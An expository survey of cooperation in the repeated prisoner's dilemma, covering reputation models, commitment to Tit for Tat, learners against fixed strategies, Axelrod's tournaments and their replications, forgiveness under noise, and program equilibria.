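In the last round, the agents can cooperate at a level of 0.01. In the round before, they can cooperate at 0.02, because an agent that saved 0.02 points by defecting would lose the net gain of 0.01 from the last round. One round earlier, the future gains at stake total 0.03, so the level can be 0.04. The level doubles with each step back, reaching 0.64 with seven rounds left, and the agents can cooperate fully with eight or more left. With a tolerance one hundred times smaller, full cooperation ends only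 seven rounds earlier, when 14 rounds are left.

Benoît and Krishna prove a related result for games with continuous moves in which some outcome is better for everyone than the one-round equilibrium. In long games between patient agents, any positive limit on the total shortfall, however small, is enough to support the full range of payoffs. With only two moves, the process cannot start at such small tolerances, because the smallest sacrifice in the last round is 1 point.

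### An agent that may be a Tit for Tat player

Two agents that accept nothing less than their best payoff can still cooperate if one of them doubts that the other is rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that there is a small probability p that the first agent can play only Tit for Tat, and that otherwise it is rational. The second agent is rational but doesn't know which kind of partner it has. Both know the number of rounds. At every point, each agent chooses its best strategy given its beliefs, which it updates as it observes the other's moves.

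A three-round game shows why a rational first agent would imitate Tit for Tat, although p, the probability that the first agent really plays Tit for Tat, has to be large in so short a game. Let p be 3/4. Rational agents defect in round 3. The second agent still cooperates in round 2, because a Tit for Tat partner will then cooperate in round 3, when the second agent can defect and earn 5 points. A rational first agent can exploit this by defecting in round 2, as long as it hasn't revealed itself by defecting in round 1. It earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 points this way, compared with 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 if it defects from the start. The second agent can foresee this, but it still does best to cooperate in the first two rounds, which earns it 9.25 points on average, compared with 9 for its best alternative.

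In a longer game, a much smaller p is enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument has four steps:

1. Once it is common knowledge that the first agent is rational, backward induction applies and both agents defect until the end. The first agent gives itself away by making any move that Tit for Tat would not make.
2. With n rounds left, a second agent that has just cooperated can continue until its partner defects, and then defect for good. Compared with mutual defection, this gains 2n points against Tit for Tat and loses at most 1 point against a rational partner. The expected gain is at least 2pn − 1.
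3. A rational first agent that plays Tit for Tat ends up within 5 points of its partner. Allowing for the case in which the second agent has just defected, the first agent can expect to gain at least 2p(n − 1) − 7 points over mutual defection.
4. If the first agent instead defects on a cooperating partner, it gains 4 points over mutual defection in that round and nothing afterwards. Imitating Tit for Tat is therefore better whenever more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain.

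For p = 1%, a rational first agent plays exactly like Tit for Tat until 602 rounds are left. The second agent learns nothing from these moves, so its estimate of p stays at 1%. It could still defect during this time, but its partner would retaliate, and it would lose points with each spell of defection. This limits how often it can defect in any equilibrium.

The table gives upper limits on defection. The middle column applies to equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents, and the last column to all equilibria.

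| Probability of Tit for Tat | Final rounds in which defection is possible, best equilibria | Total rounds with defection, any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | about 330 |
| 1% | 603 | about 3,210 |
| 0.1% | 6,003 | about 32,010 |

None of these limits depends on the length of the game. With p = 1%, the best equilibria have at least 397 cooperative rounds in a game of 1,000 and at least 99,397 in a game of 100,000. The limit for all equilibria does not guarantee any cooperation in the shorter game, but it guarantees cooperation in at least 96% of the rounds in the longer one. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. With one set of payoffs, the formula for the best equilibria allows ten rounds of defection even when the second agent is certain that it faces Tit for Tat, although the second agent should then defect only in the last round.

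The second agent's doubt can also lead it to end a run of mutual defection that it started. The first agent has only retaliated, as Tit for Tat would, so p hasn't changed. If the second agent returns to cooperation with n rounds left, it can expect to gain at least 2p(n − 1) − 2 points over permanent defection. For p = 1%, this is positive when more than 101 rounds remain. The agents can't return to cooperation once the first agent has defected without provocation. The model doesn't allow for accidental errors, so the second agent would treat a single unprovoked defection as proof that the first agent was rational.

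### Which irrational type the agent suspects

The suspected type has to respond to what its partner does. If the second agent suspects only that the first might always defect or always cooperate, backward induction still leads to defection in every round.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a type that makes rational choices but values mutual cooperation more than defecting on a cooperator. If each agent thinks the other might be of this type, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds. There are also equilibria without lasting cooperation, because such an agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to. If only one agent might be of this type, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Suspecting that the other agent plays Tit for Tat has a stronger effect, because a Tit for Tat player cooperates first and rewards cooperation whatever it expects its partner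 to do.

Earlier theorists had supported different outcomes by assuming different types of irrational agent, which suggested that one could judge an outcome by how plausible its type was. Benoît and Krishna show that a single type can support all of them. Their irrational agent is indifferent between all outcomes, so it is willing to carry out any reward or punishment. The doubt need only be about whether the other agent will be rational at the end of the game, so they suggest "senility" as a better description than irrationality.

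In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) obtain a stronger result for games in which one outcome is best for both agents. If each agent thinks the other might be following a fixed strategy with limited memory, every equilibrium without randomization has payoffs close to those of that outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, since each agent's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates.

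### Doubt about the number of rounds

Rational agents can also cooperate when they are unsure of the game's length rather than of each other. In Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999), the agents always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and nearly always know it exactly. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, sets the margin at one round.

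Such a small margin matters because backward induction needs an upper bound on the number of rounds that is common knowledge. Suppose an agent believes that the game will last 1,000 rounds, give or take one. It may have to allow for a partner that expects 1,001, and that partner may have to allow for an agent that expects 1,002. Although each agent has its own upper bound, there may be no bound that holds across the whole chain of beliefs about beliefs.

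In Neyman's theorem, the agents' shared knowledge of the game's length is limited. With probability 1 − x, both agents know the exact number of rounds N, know that they both know it, and so on for about xN levels. For x = 1% and N = 1,000, that is ten levels, whereas backward induction from round 1,000 needs about a thousand. Even if the probability of a length far from the expected one is exponentially small, subgame-perfect equilibria can come close to any average payoffs that give each agent at least what it can guarantee itself. Cooperation is again only one possible outcome, whereas the suspicion that the other agent plays Tit for Tat guarantees cooperation for most of a sufficiently long game.

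### Real limits and suspected ones

Radner's agents must be willing to give up the last 2 points. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, neither agent gives up anything it could expect to gain, and the first agent need not have any limit. The second agent may know this. If the first agent is unsure whether the second knows, it still imitates Tit for Tat, hoping to deceive the second agent, which plays along because it benefits too. The doubt can also concern higher levels of what each agent knows about the other's knowledge, as long as it never becomes common knowledge that the first agent is not a Tit for Tat player.

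The model doesn't explain where the initial doubt comes from. Skyrms suggests basing such beliefs on how well the members of a population typically reason and how much they tolerate. If 1% of the programs in a pool play only Tit for Tat, a rational program that meets a random partner has good reason to set p at 1%. A few agents with a real limit can then sustain cooperation among many that have none. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behavior well.

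Cooperation based on doubting the other agent's rationality can end when the agents disclose what they are. If two rational programs made it common knowledge that neither was a Tit for Tat player, both would defect for the rest of the game. But two agents that accept nearly best payoffs, and so are willing to forgo 2 points in the last round, could announce this and still cooperate.

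## Committing to a simple rule such as Tit for Tat

Suppose one of two agents can only play Tit for Tat, and its rational partner knows this. In a game of exactly 200 rounds, the partner's best reply is to cooperate for 199 rounds and defect in the last. The partner earns 602 points and the Tit for Tat player 597. If both had been free to choose their best move in every round, backward induction would have left them with 200 points each. The Tit for Tat player therefore finishes 5 points behind its partner but earns 397 more than it would have without the commitment.

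An agent gains by committing to Tit for Tat because this gives its partner a reason to cooperate. The rule answers each cooperative move with cooperation in the next round. An agent that instead works out its best move in each round ends up defecting whatever its partner has done, so the partner has no reason to cooperate.

### The best reply to Tit for Tat

When there is no known last round, the best reply to Tit for Tat depends on δ. Tit for Tat responds only to its partner's last move, so the partner's prospects depend only on whether Tit for Tat is about to cooperate or defect. The partner can therefore do no better than to choose one move for each of these two situations and stick to it. That leaves three possible courses of play from the start of the game. Constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and constant defection is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), the same as against Grim Trigger. Alternating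 between the two, starting with defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²).

Cooperation is again at least as good as constant defection when δ ≥ 1/2. It is at least as good as alternation when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. The second condition is stricter, so cooperation is a best reply only when δ ≥ 2/3.

| δ | Constant cooperation | Constant defection | Alternation |
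|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

Constant defection is best when δ is below 1/4, and alternation is best between 1/4 and 2/3. Tit for Tat needs a more patient partner than Grim Trigger does because it forgives. After defecting, a partner can restore Tit for Tat's cooperation by playing a single C while it retaliates, and can then defect again. For other payoffs, the two conditions for cooperation to be best are δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). If δ is the chance of another round, a δ of 2/3 means the game lasts three rounds on average, so the requirement is modest.

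### Getting out of mutual defection

These calculations assume that Tit for Tat starts by cooperating. If the agents are already at DD, Tit for Tat never cooperates first, however much both would gain from mutual cooperation. The review *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task* lists this as one of the strategy's two main weaknesses, along with its failure to take full advantage of a partner that always cooperates.

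The partner can end the lock-in by cooperating twice in a row, though it loses P − S, or 1 point, in the first round. A partner that explores at random will eventually play the first C by chance. If it then goes straight back to D, it scores 3 points more over the two rounds than by defecting in both, but mutual defection resumes. To learn that cooperating again is better, the partner has to connect Tit for Tat's cooperation with its own C in the round before.

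### Learners facing a fixed rule

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired Q-learners with Tit for Tat and with each other. All the learners found the best reply to Tit for Tat. Pairs of learners had more trouble, because each learner's behavior kept changing while the other was adapting to it, and neither began with a policy that encouraged cooperation. The learners that did best against each other remembered more past rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

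Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call such learners followers, because they look for the best reply to their partner's behavior as if their own behavior didn't affect the partner's. A leader is a fixed strategy designed to account for the follower's reply. Their leader "Godfather" picks a pair of moves that gives both agents more than they can guarantee themselves, and plays its half. Whenever its partner doesn't play the other half, Godfather's next move limits the partner to its guaranteed payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is Tit for Tat. A second leader, "Bully", always plays the move that earns it the most once the follower has adjusted, which here is D.

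They tested two Q-learners, one with no memory of earlier rounds and one that remembered its own last move. Both used δ = 0.9 and chose at random between the two moves in 10% of rounds, so they played their lower-rated move 5% of the time. Each run lasted 30,000 rounds. The table shows each partner's average payoff per round against the two learners, averaged across the last 5,000 rounds of 100 runs.

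| Learner | Partner: learner without memory | Partner: learner with memory | Partner: Always Defect | Partner: Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Remembers its own last move | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |

Two learners that always rated D higher would average about 1.15 from their random moves alone, so the pairs of learners had barely moved away from mutual defection. Only Tit for Tat paired with the learner with memory reached cooperation. The learner's score fell 0.05 points short of full cooperation because of exploration, since a random D followed by a C earns it 5 points over two rounds instead of 6.

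For that learner, its own last move shows what Tit for Tat will do next. If it has just cooperated, cooperating again is worth 30 points in the long run and defecting is worth 29.3. If it has just defected, cooperating is worth 27 and defecting 25.3. Cooperating is better in both cases, though the first margin is narrow enough for a learner with rough estimates to miss. The learner without memory can't make this comparison, because Tit for Tat's punishment arrives a round after the defection that caused it. Its results varied widely from run to run, and Littman and Stone suggest that Tit for Tat sometimes led it to cooperate.

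In games more complex than the prisoner's dilemma, there may be no single move that counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) used deep reinforcement learning to build agents for such games that, like Tit for Tat, start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and forgive.

### Gaining from being the less flexible agent

A leader can also take more than an equal share. In the game of chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents, so the best reply to a partner that always defects is to cooperate. The learner with memory therefore gave way to Bully. With payoffs of T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 1.5, Bully averaged 3.37 points against this learner, and Godfather averaged 2.95.

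Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, prove a general version of this advantage. One agent has no limits. The other must use a connected finite automaton, meaning one that can get from any of its states to any other. Nothing the unlimited agent does to such a machine is irreversible, so it can experiment until it has worked the machine out, and the points it loses meanwhile don't affect its long-run average. Experimenting and then playing the best reply is a dominant strategy: no other strategy earns more against any machine of this kind. (Against Grim Trigger, which never leaves its D state and so isn't connected, a single experiment could do permanent damage.)

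The limited agent can count on this and choose the machine whose best reply suits it most, which Gilboa and Samet compare to blackmail. For example, a five-state machine could alternate between C and D as long as its partner always cooperates, and answer any defection by defecting until the partner has cooperated three times in a row. The partner's main options have these long-run averages:

| Partner's behavior | Partner's average | Machine's average |
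|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Defect whenever the machine cooperates, then cooperate until the punishment ends | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round and accept 1.5 points. It would be better off if it had committed to resisting before the other agent chose the machine, but an agent that always plays its best reply can't make that threat. The advantage disappears if both agents use the machine, because they both cooperate in round 1, defect in round 2 and then punish each other forever.

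In a zero-sum game, being limited to a finite automaton only harms an agent. Gilboa and Samet show that an unlimited opponent can hold any finite automaton to the payoff the automaton can guarantee itself. Being predictable helps an agent only when its partner's best reply can also benefit that agent.

### Choosing to be less rational

If limits on its rationality can benefit an agent, it might adopt one on purpose. In *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues model people who learn over a lifetime which "persona" earns them the most. A persona is a set of preferences that a person acts on in a game, which may differ from their real ones. It can include concern for the other player's payoff, or a tendency to choose better moves more often than worse ones, but not always.

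One of their applications is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travelers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both travelers the lower claim, adding $2 for whoever made it and subtracting $2 for the other. Each traveler wants to undercut the other slightly, so two rational travelers both claim $2. But if one is sure to claim a random whole number of dollars, the other's best reply is $96 or $97. With a reply of $97, the random traveler averages $52.80 and the rational one $49.08.

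Randomness alone does not produce cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best reply to any mixture of moves. Concern for the other agent's payoff can help, depending on the payoffs. Suppose an agent adds w times the other agent's payoff to its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates with a cooperator only if w is at least 2/3, but it cooperates with a defector whenever w is above 1/4. Any agent that cooperates with a cooperator would therefore also cooperate with a defector, so a selfish partner could exploit it.

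With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an agent with w = 1/2 rates C at 4.5 and D at 4 against a cooperator, and C at 2 and D at 3 against a defector. Two such agents can cooperate in a single round. Neither gains by adopting a selfish persona, because its partner would then defect and it would earn 2 points instead of 3. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium between them. Wolpert and colleagues also predict that adding an incentive to cooperate can cause players to stop cooperating, and that the robustness of cooperation trades off against how much players gain from it.

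### Whether the agent will keep to its rule

Personas work only if they are binding and other people can recognize them. Wolpert and colleagues cite evidence that people signal their personas through their behavior, body language and tone of voice. But a program's owner can rewrite it between rounds, and the owner of a program that plays Tit for Tat has a good reason to do so.

Suppose two Tit for Tat agents have been cooperating and one defects once. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the agent that retaliates. If it overlooks the defection, cooperation resumes at once and is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ exceeds 2/3. A sufficiently patient agent would therefore rather not carry out the threat that makes cooperation its partner's best reply. A partner that expects the agent to reconsider after each round has little reason to fear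 this threat.

An agent can publish its code, but this reveals only the rule it is following now. Inferring the rule from past play has the same weakness, because a learner that has come to trust Tit for Tat will notice a rewrite only after losing points to it. A credible commitment therefore needs something that prevents or penalizes later changes. A third party could run both programs, as a tournament organizer does, or each agent could leave a deposit that it forfeits if it changes its code. Over 200 undiscounted rounds against a Tit for Tat player, an agent can gain at most 2 points by abandoning Tit for Tat, which it does by defecting in the last round, so any deposit worth more than 2 points is enough.

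Even a temporary commitment is valuable. If an agent's code is frozen for only the first 150 of 200 rounds, a rational partner cooperates for 149 of them, defects in round 150, and both defect from then on. The committed agent earns 497 points and its partner 502, far more than the 200 each would earn if both defected throughout.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for Tat became well known through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organized, in which no program could be changed once play began. In 1979, he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to enter the first. Each of the 14 entries played exactly 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the most points over all its matches won. Tit for Tat came first with an average of 504 points a match, and the runner-up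 averaged 500. Two programs that cooperated in every round would each have scored 600.

Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than its partner has. It won by getting other programs to cooperate. A large part of its lead over most other cooperative entries came from playing Downing, a program that estimated how its opponent responded to each move and chose its own moves accordingly. Tit for Tat scored 597 against Downing, while six of the other seven programs in the top eight scored between 158 and 309. Downing was a follower in Littman and Stone's sense, and Tit for Tat's responses were easy to predict.

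The second tournament had 63 programs. Their authors knew the results of the first tournament but not how long the matches would last. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair of programs. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to its being "nice" (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that the first result depended on the tournament's design. Tit for Tat won no matches, so it came last when programs were ranked by matches won. They also used the original scores to replay the tournament with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible divisions into groups, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time, while two other programs won 30% and 25%. Both had scored 600 to Tit for Tat's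 595 in their matches against it, which is the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. This earns the same score as cooperating throughout, but it beats Tit for Tat in a close final.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the tournament's surviving code 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result was likely but far from certain. Otto Borufsen's entry, which won 31%, played much like Tit for Tat but could also recover from mutual defection and from taking turns defecting. Every 25 rounds, it also checked whether its opponent seemed random or hostile.

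The original entries suited Tit for Tat. They cooperated in 75% of moves on average, many because they were designed to do well with Tit for Tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Automated training had produced most of the strategies above it.

### Tit for Tat in larger and noisier fields

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection of between 3 and 195 strategies. A quarter were standard tournaments with a fixed number of rounds, a quarter added noise that flipped some moves, a quarter ended at random, and a quarter had both noise and a random end. Tit for Tat was not in the top 15 in any of the four types, and no strategy did well in all of them. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments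 and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), gives Tit for Tat a median rank of 0.34 in standard tournaments, which is respectable for a rule with two states, on a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last.

These rankings also depend on which opponents are in the field. Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments were trained against strategies from the same collection, and two others could look up the number of rounds and defected in the last two. Entrants can also make the field more favorable to themselves. In a 2004 tournament that Glynatsi and Knight describe, a team from Southampton University took the top three places by submitting 60 programs that recognized one another and colluded to raise one member's score.

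Glynatsi and colleagues revise much of Axelrod's advice, finding that successful strategies can be clever and a little envious, and should be more generous than Tit for Tat when there is noise. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Tit for Tat comes close to that rate by copying each partner, which may explain its early success.

Copying the opponent's last move becomes a handicap when moves can go wrong, because Tit for Tat retaliates even against accidental defections. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each move. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Tit for Tat finished outside the top ten.

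## Random errors and deliberate forgiveness between fixed strategies

Suppose two Tit for Tat agents each play the opposite of their intended move with probability e, independently of each other. In the long run they cooperate half the time, however small e is.

### Two Tit for Tat agents that make errors

The moves in one round determine what both agents intend in the next. The pair is therefore always in one of four states, and play is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The table gives these probabilities for e = 1%.

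| Last round | Intended next | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| CD | DC | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| DC | CD | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| DD | DD | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

The columns add up to 100%, as the rows do, so if the pair is equally likely to be in any of the four states, it will be equally likely to be in any of them a round later. For any e strictly between 0 and 1, every state can lead to every other, so the pair approaches these equal shares wherever it starts. Errors then take the pair out of DD as often as out of CC, and each agent cooperates in 50% of rounds and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

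The size of e only affects how quickly this happens. The first agent's move in round 10 copies the second agent's move in round 9, which copied the first agent's move in round 8. The game therefore contains two separate chains of copied moves, and each error switches one chain from C to D or from D to C. If the agents start by cooperating, the chance that an agent plays C in round n is 1/2 + (1 − 2e)^n/2. With e = 1%, this is 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100.

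Whether errors help therefore depends on the starting point. Over 200 rounds with e = 1%, a pair that starts by cooperating averages 2.46 points a round, compared with 3 without errors. A pair that starts from mutual defection averages 1.98, compared with 1 without errors.

If errors can turn a D into a C but never a C into a D, each line of copying eventually switches to C and stays there. With a 1% chance of error per move, a pair in DD takes about 50 rounds on average to make the first switch, after which the agents take turns defecting. The second switch takes about 100 more rounds and makes cooperation permanent. If errors can only turn a C into a D, the pair ends in permanent defection. When both kinds of error occur, the long-run rate of cooperation is b/(a + b), where a is the chance that a C turns into a D and b is the chance that a D turns into a C. Cooperation is therefore 50%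 when a and b are equal and 75% when b is three times as large as a.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous Tit for Tat is designed to make b larger. After a defection, the agent intends to cooperate with probability q. With q = 1/3 and e = 1%, a D leads to a C 33.7% of the time, while a C leads to a D only 1% of the time. Two such agents cooperate in 97.1% of rounds.

If q is too high, the partner does better by defecting. For a patient partner and no errors, two conditions set the limit:

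1. *Defecting once and then cooperating must not pay.* The defection gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, Generous Tit for Tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S, or 3 points. The expected cost is at least as large as the gain when q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3.
2. *Defecting in every round must not pay.* This averages qT + (1 − q)P, or 1 + 4q points. It is no better than steady cooperation when q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2.

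The highest safe value is the smaller of the two, 1/3. Molander analyzed the best level of generosity in 1985. Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that Generous Tit for Tat, rather than Tit for Tat, eventually wins in an evolutionary model with random errors, as the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts.

The limit is lower for an impatient partner, which gives less weight to later retaliation. It is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where even Tit for Tat only just deters defection. Errors also lower the limit slightly, to about 0.325 at e = 1% for a patient partner, because the partner sometimes meets defection even after cooperating.

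Forgiveness lowers the agent's score against an unresponsive partner. Without errors, Tit for Tat and Always Defect both average 1 point in the long run when they play each other. Generous Tit for Tat with q = 1/3 averages only 2/3 of a point against Always Defect, which averages 7/3. An agent that can choose its strategy still has no reason to defect, because cooperating with Generous Tit for Tat would earn it an average of 3 points.

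With a smaller q, an agent loses much less to a defector and still gets most of the benefit. With q = 0.1 and e = 1%, two Generous Tit for Tat agents cooperate in 91.5% of rounds. Against Always Defect, an agent with these settings averages 0.92 points, compared with 0.69 at q = 1/3.

Only one of the two agents needs to forgive. When Generous Tit for Tat with q = 1/3 plays ordinary Tit for Tat at e = 1%, both agents cooperate in about 95% of rounds. The forgiving agent averages 2.92 points and its partner gains slightly more, at 2.97, but both earn far more than the 2.25 that two ordinary Tit for Tat agents average.

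### Two other ways to recover from an error

Generous Tit for Tat relies on chance to end a cycle of retaliation, whereas Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Contrite Tit for Tat can end it in two rounds without randomness.

Contrite Tit for Tat keeps track of each agent's "standing". Both agents start in good standing. An agent loses it by defecting when the rule called for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating once. The rule is to defect only when the agent is in good standing and its partner is not. An agent that defects by mistake therefore doesn't retaliate when its partner defects in response.

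The table shows what happens when the second agent defects by mistake in round 2 and neither agent makes another error.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points lost by first agent | Points lost by second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | CC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2 | 2 |
| Grim Trigger | CC | CD | DC | DD | DD | 5 | 5 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | CC | CD | DD | CC | CC | 5 | 0 |
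| Contrite Tit for Tat | CC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 1 | 1 |

The losses for Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger continue to grow after round 5. With Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, both agents defect in round 3 because their previous moves differed. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. The agent that made the mistake loses nothing, because the 5 points it gained make up for the round of mutual defection, while its partner bears the whole loss. With Contrite Tit for Tat, each agent exploits the other once, so they share the loss equally.

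### Long-run results with a 1% error rate

Solving the Markov chain for each strategy gives its long-run results. In the table, every agent, including Always Defect, plays the wrong move 1% of the time.

| Strategy | Cooperation with a copy | Payoff with a copy | Payoff against Always Defect | Payoff of Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 99.0% | 2.99 | 0.04 | 4.94 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 98.0% | 2.98 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
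| Generous Tit for Tat, q = 1/3 | 97.1% | 2.97 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 97.1% | 2.95 | 0.54 | 2.99 |
| Tit for Tat | 50.0% | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Grim Trigger | 1.0% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

A pair of Always Cooperate players scores as high as any pair can with these errors, but the strategy has no defense against defectors. Contrite Tit for Tat comes within 0.01 points of that score and concedes no more to Always Defect than Tit for Tat does.

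Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is vulnerable to Always Defect with these payoffs. It cooperates with Always Defect in half the rounds, because each mutual defection prompts it to cooperate again. Always Defect averages 2.985 points against it, while a second Win-Stay, Lose-Shift agent averages 2.951. A payoff-maximizing partner would therefore defect against it, but not against Generous or Contrite Tit for Tat. The strategy does better when R is more than halfway between P and T, as it is with the payoffs in Rubinstein's 1986 paper. It also exploits partners that never retaliate. After defecting on Always Cooperate by accident, it keeps defecting until another error occurs, and it averages 3.97 points in the long run.

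As the error rate e falls towards zero, so does the share of defections for the three strategies that recover. That share is about 2e for Contrite Tit for Tat and about 3e for the other two. For Tit for Tat it remains at one half however rare errors become. When e is exactly zero, though, Tit for Tat cooperates perfectly with its copy, so a test without errors can be misleading.

### When agents misread each other's moves

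The agents so far have made errors of action, which Au and Nau (2006) also study in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* After such an error, both agents can see what happened, and the one that made it knows it did. When an agent makes an error of perception, it misreads its partner's move, and neither agent notices at the time.

For Tit for Tat, misreading a move has the same effect as playing the wrong one. An agent that misreads a C as a D defects in the next round, and the two agents then take turns defecting. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, uses this pattern to illustrate the strategy's weakness. If each agent misreads 1% of moves, cooperation again settles at 50%. The two kinds of error also have the same effect on Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, so it still cooperates in 97.1% of rounds. This fits Romero's finding that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers from false signals.

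Generous Tit for Tat does slightly better with errors of perception, at 98.1%, because it forgives a third of the defections it perceives by mistake. An error of action, however, produces a real defection that its partner has to forgive.

Contrite Tit for Tat loses its whole advantage if every error is one of perception. An agent then always plays the move its rule calls for, so it believes it is always in good standing and never has anything to make up for. It defects exactly when it believes that its partner has just defected, which makes it identical to Tit for Tat, and cooperation between two such agents falls to 50%. Contrition therefore needs a record of moves that both agents can trust. Two programs on the same server could read such a record from a shared log, while programs that communicate over an unreliable connection might do better with forgiveness.

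### Tournaments with errors

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three remedies using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. They found that Generous Tit for Tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors, but that Contrite Tit for Tat restored cooperation even faster when they had. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was not robust.

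Contrition works less well among players that haven't adapted because it repairs only the agent's own mistakes. When a Tit for Tat partner defects by accident, Contrite Tit for Tat retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation, and the cycle continues until another error interrupts it. When e is small, this pair cooperates in only about two thirds of rounds in the long run, compared with about 95% when Generous Tit for Tat plays Tit for Tat. Generous Tit for Tat can forgive both its partner's accidental defections and its partner's retaliation for its own.

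Forgiveness doesn't guarantee a high rank in a tournament, though. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% error rate, the winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average entry, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70%. Borufsen's entry, which had built-in ways of ending feuds, finished tenth. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, because many of them would probably have added forgiveness or error correction if the rules had included errors.

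Some of the old entries did better in a field of 272 strategies. The best of them came fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that these programs were more elaborate than the cooperative, error-free original tournament required, and that the extra mechanisms became useful once moves could go wrong.

Forgiveness also did no harm in a cooperative field without errors. Knight and colleagues added strategies from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's field, and Generous Tit for Tat with q = 0.33 came third with 2.819 points a round, while Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. A forgiving strategy loses points to persistent defectors, so this result depends on there being few of them.

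### Programs that cooperate at random so that simulation ends

Random cooperation also has a use in a one-shot game between programs. Each agent submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and chooses a single move. With no earlier rounds to respond to, a program can instead respond to what the other program would do.

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that each agent submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Neither agent can gain by submitting something else, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this is fragile because two programs with the same purpose but slightly different code defect on each other.

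A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move. But against a copy of itself, it would never finish, because each simulation would start another. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability g and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates without simulating. Each program above it in the chain then copies that move, so both agents always cooperate. With g = 1%, a program sets off 99 simulations on average. A higher g saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit.

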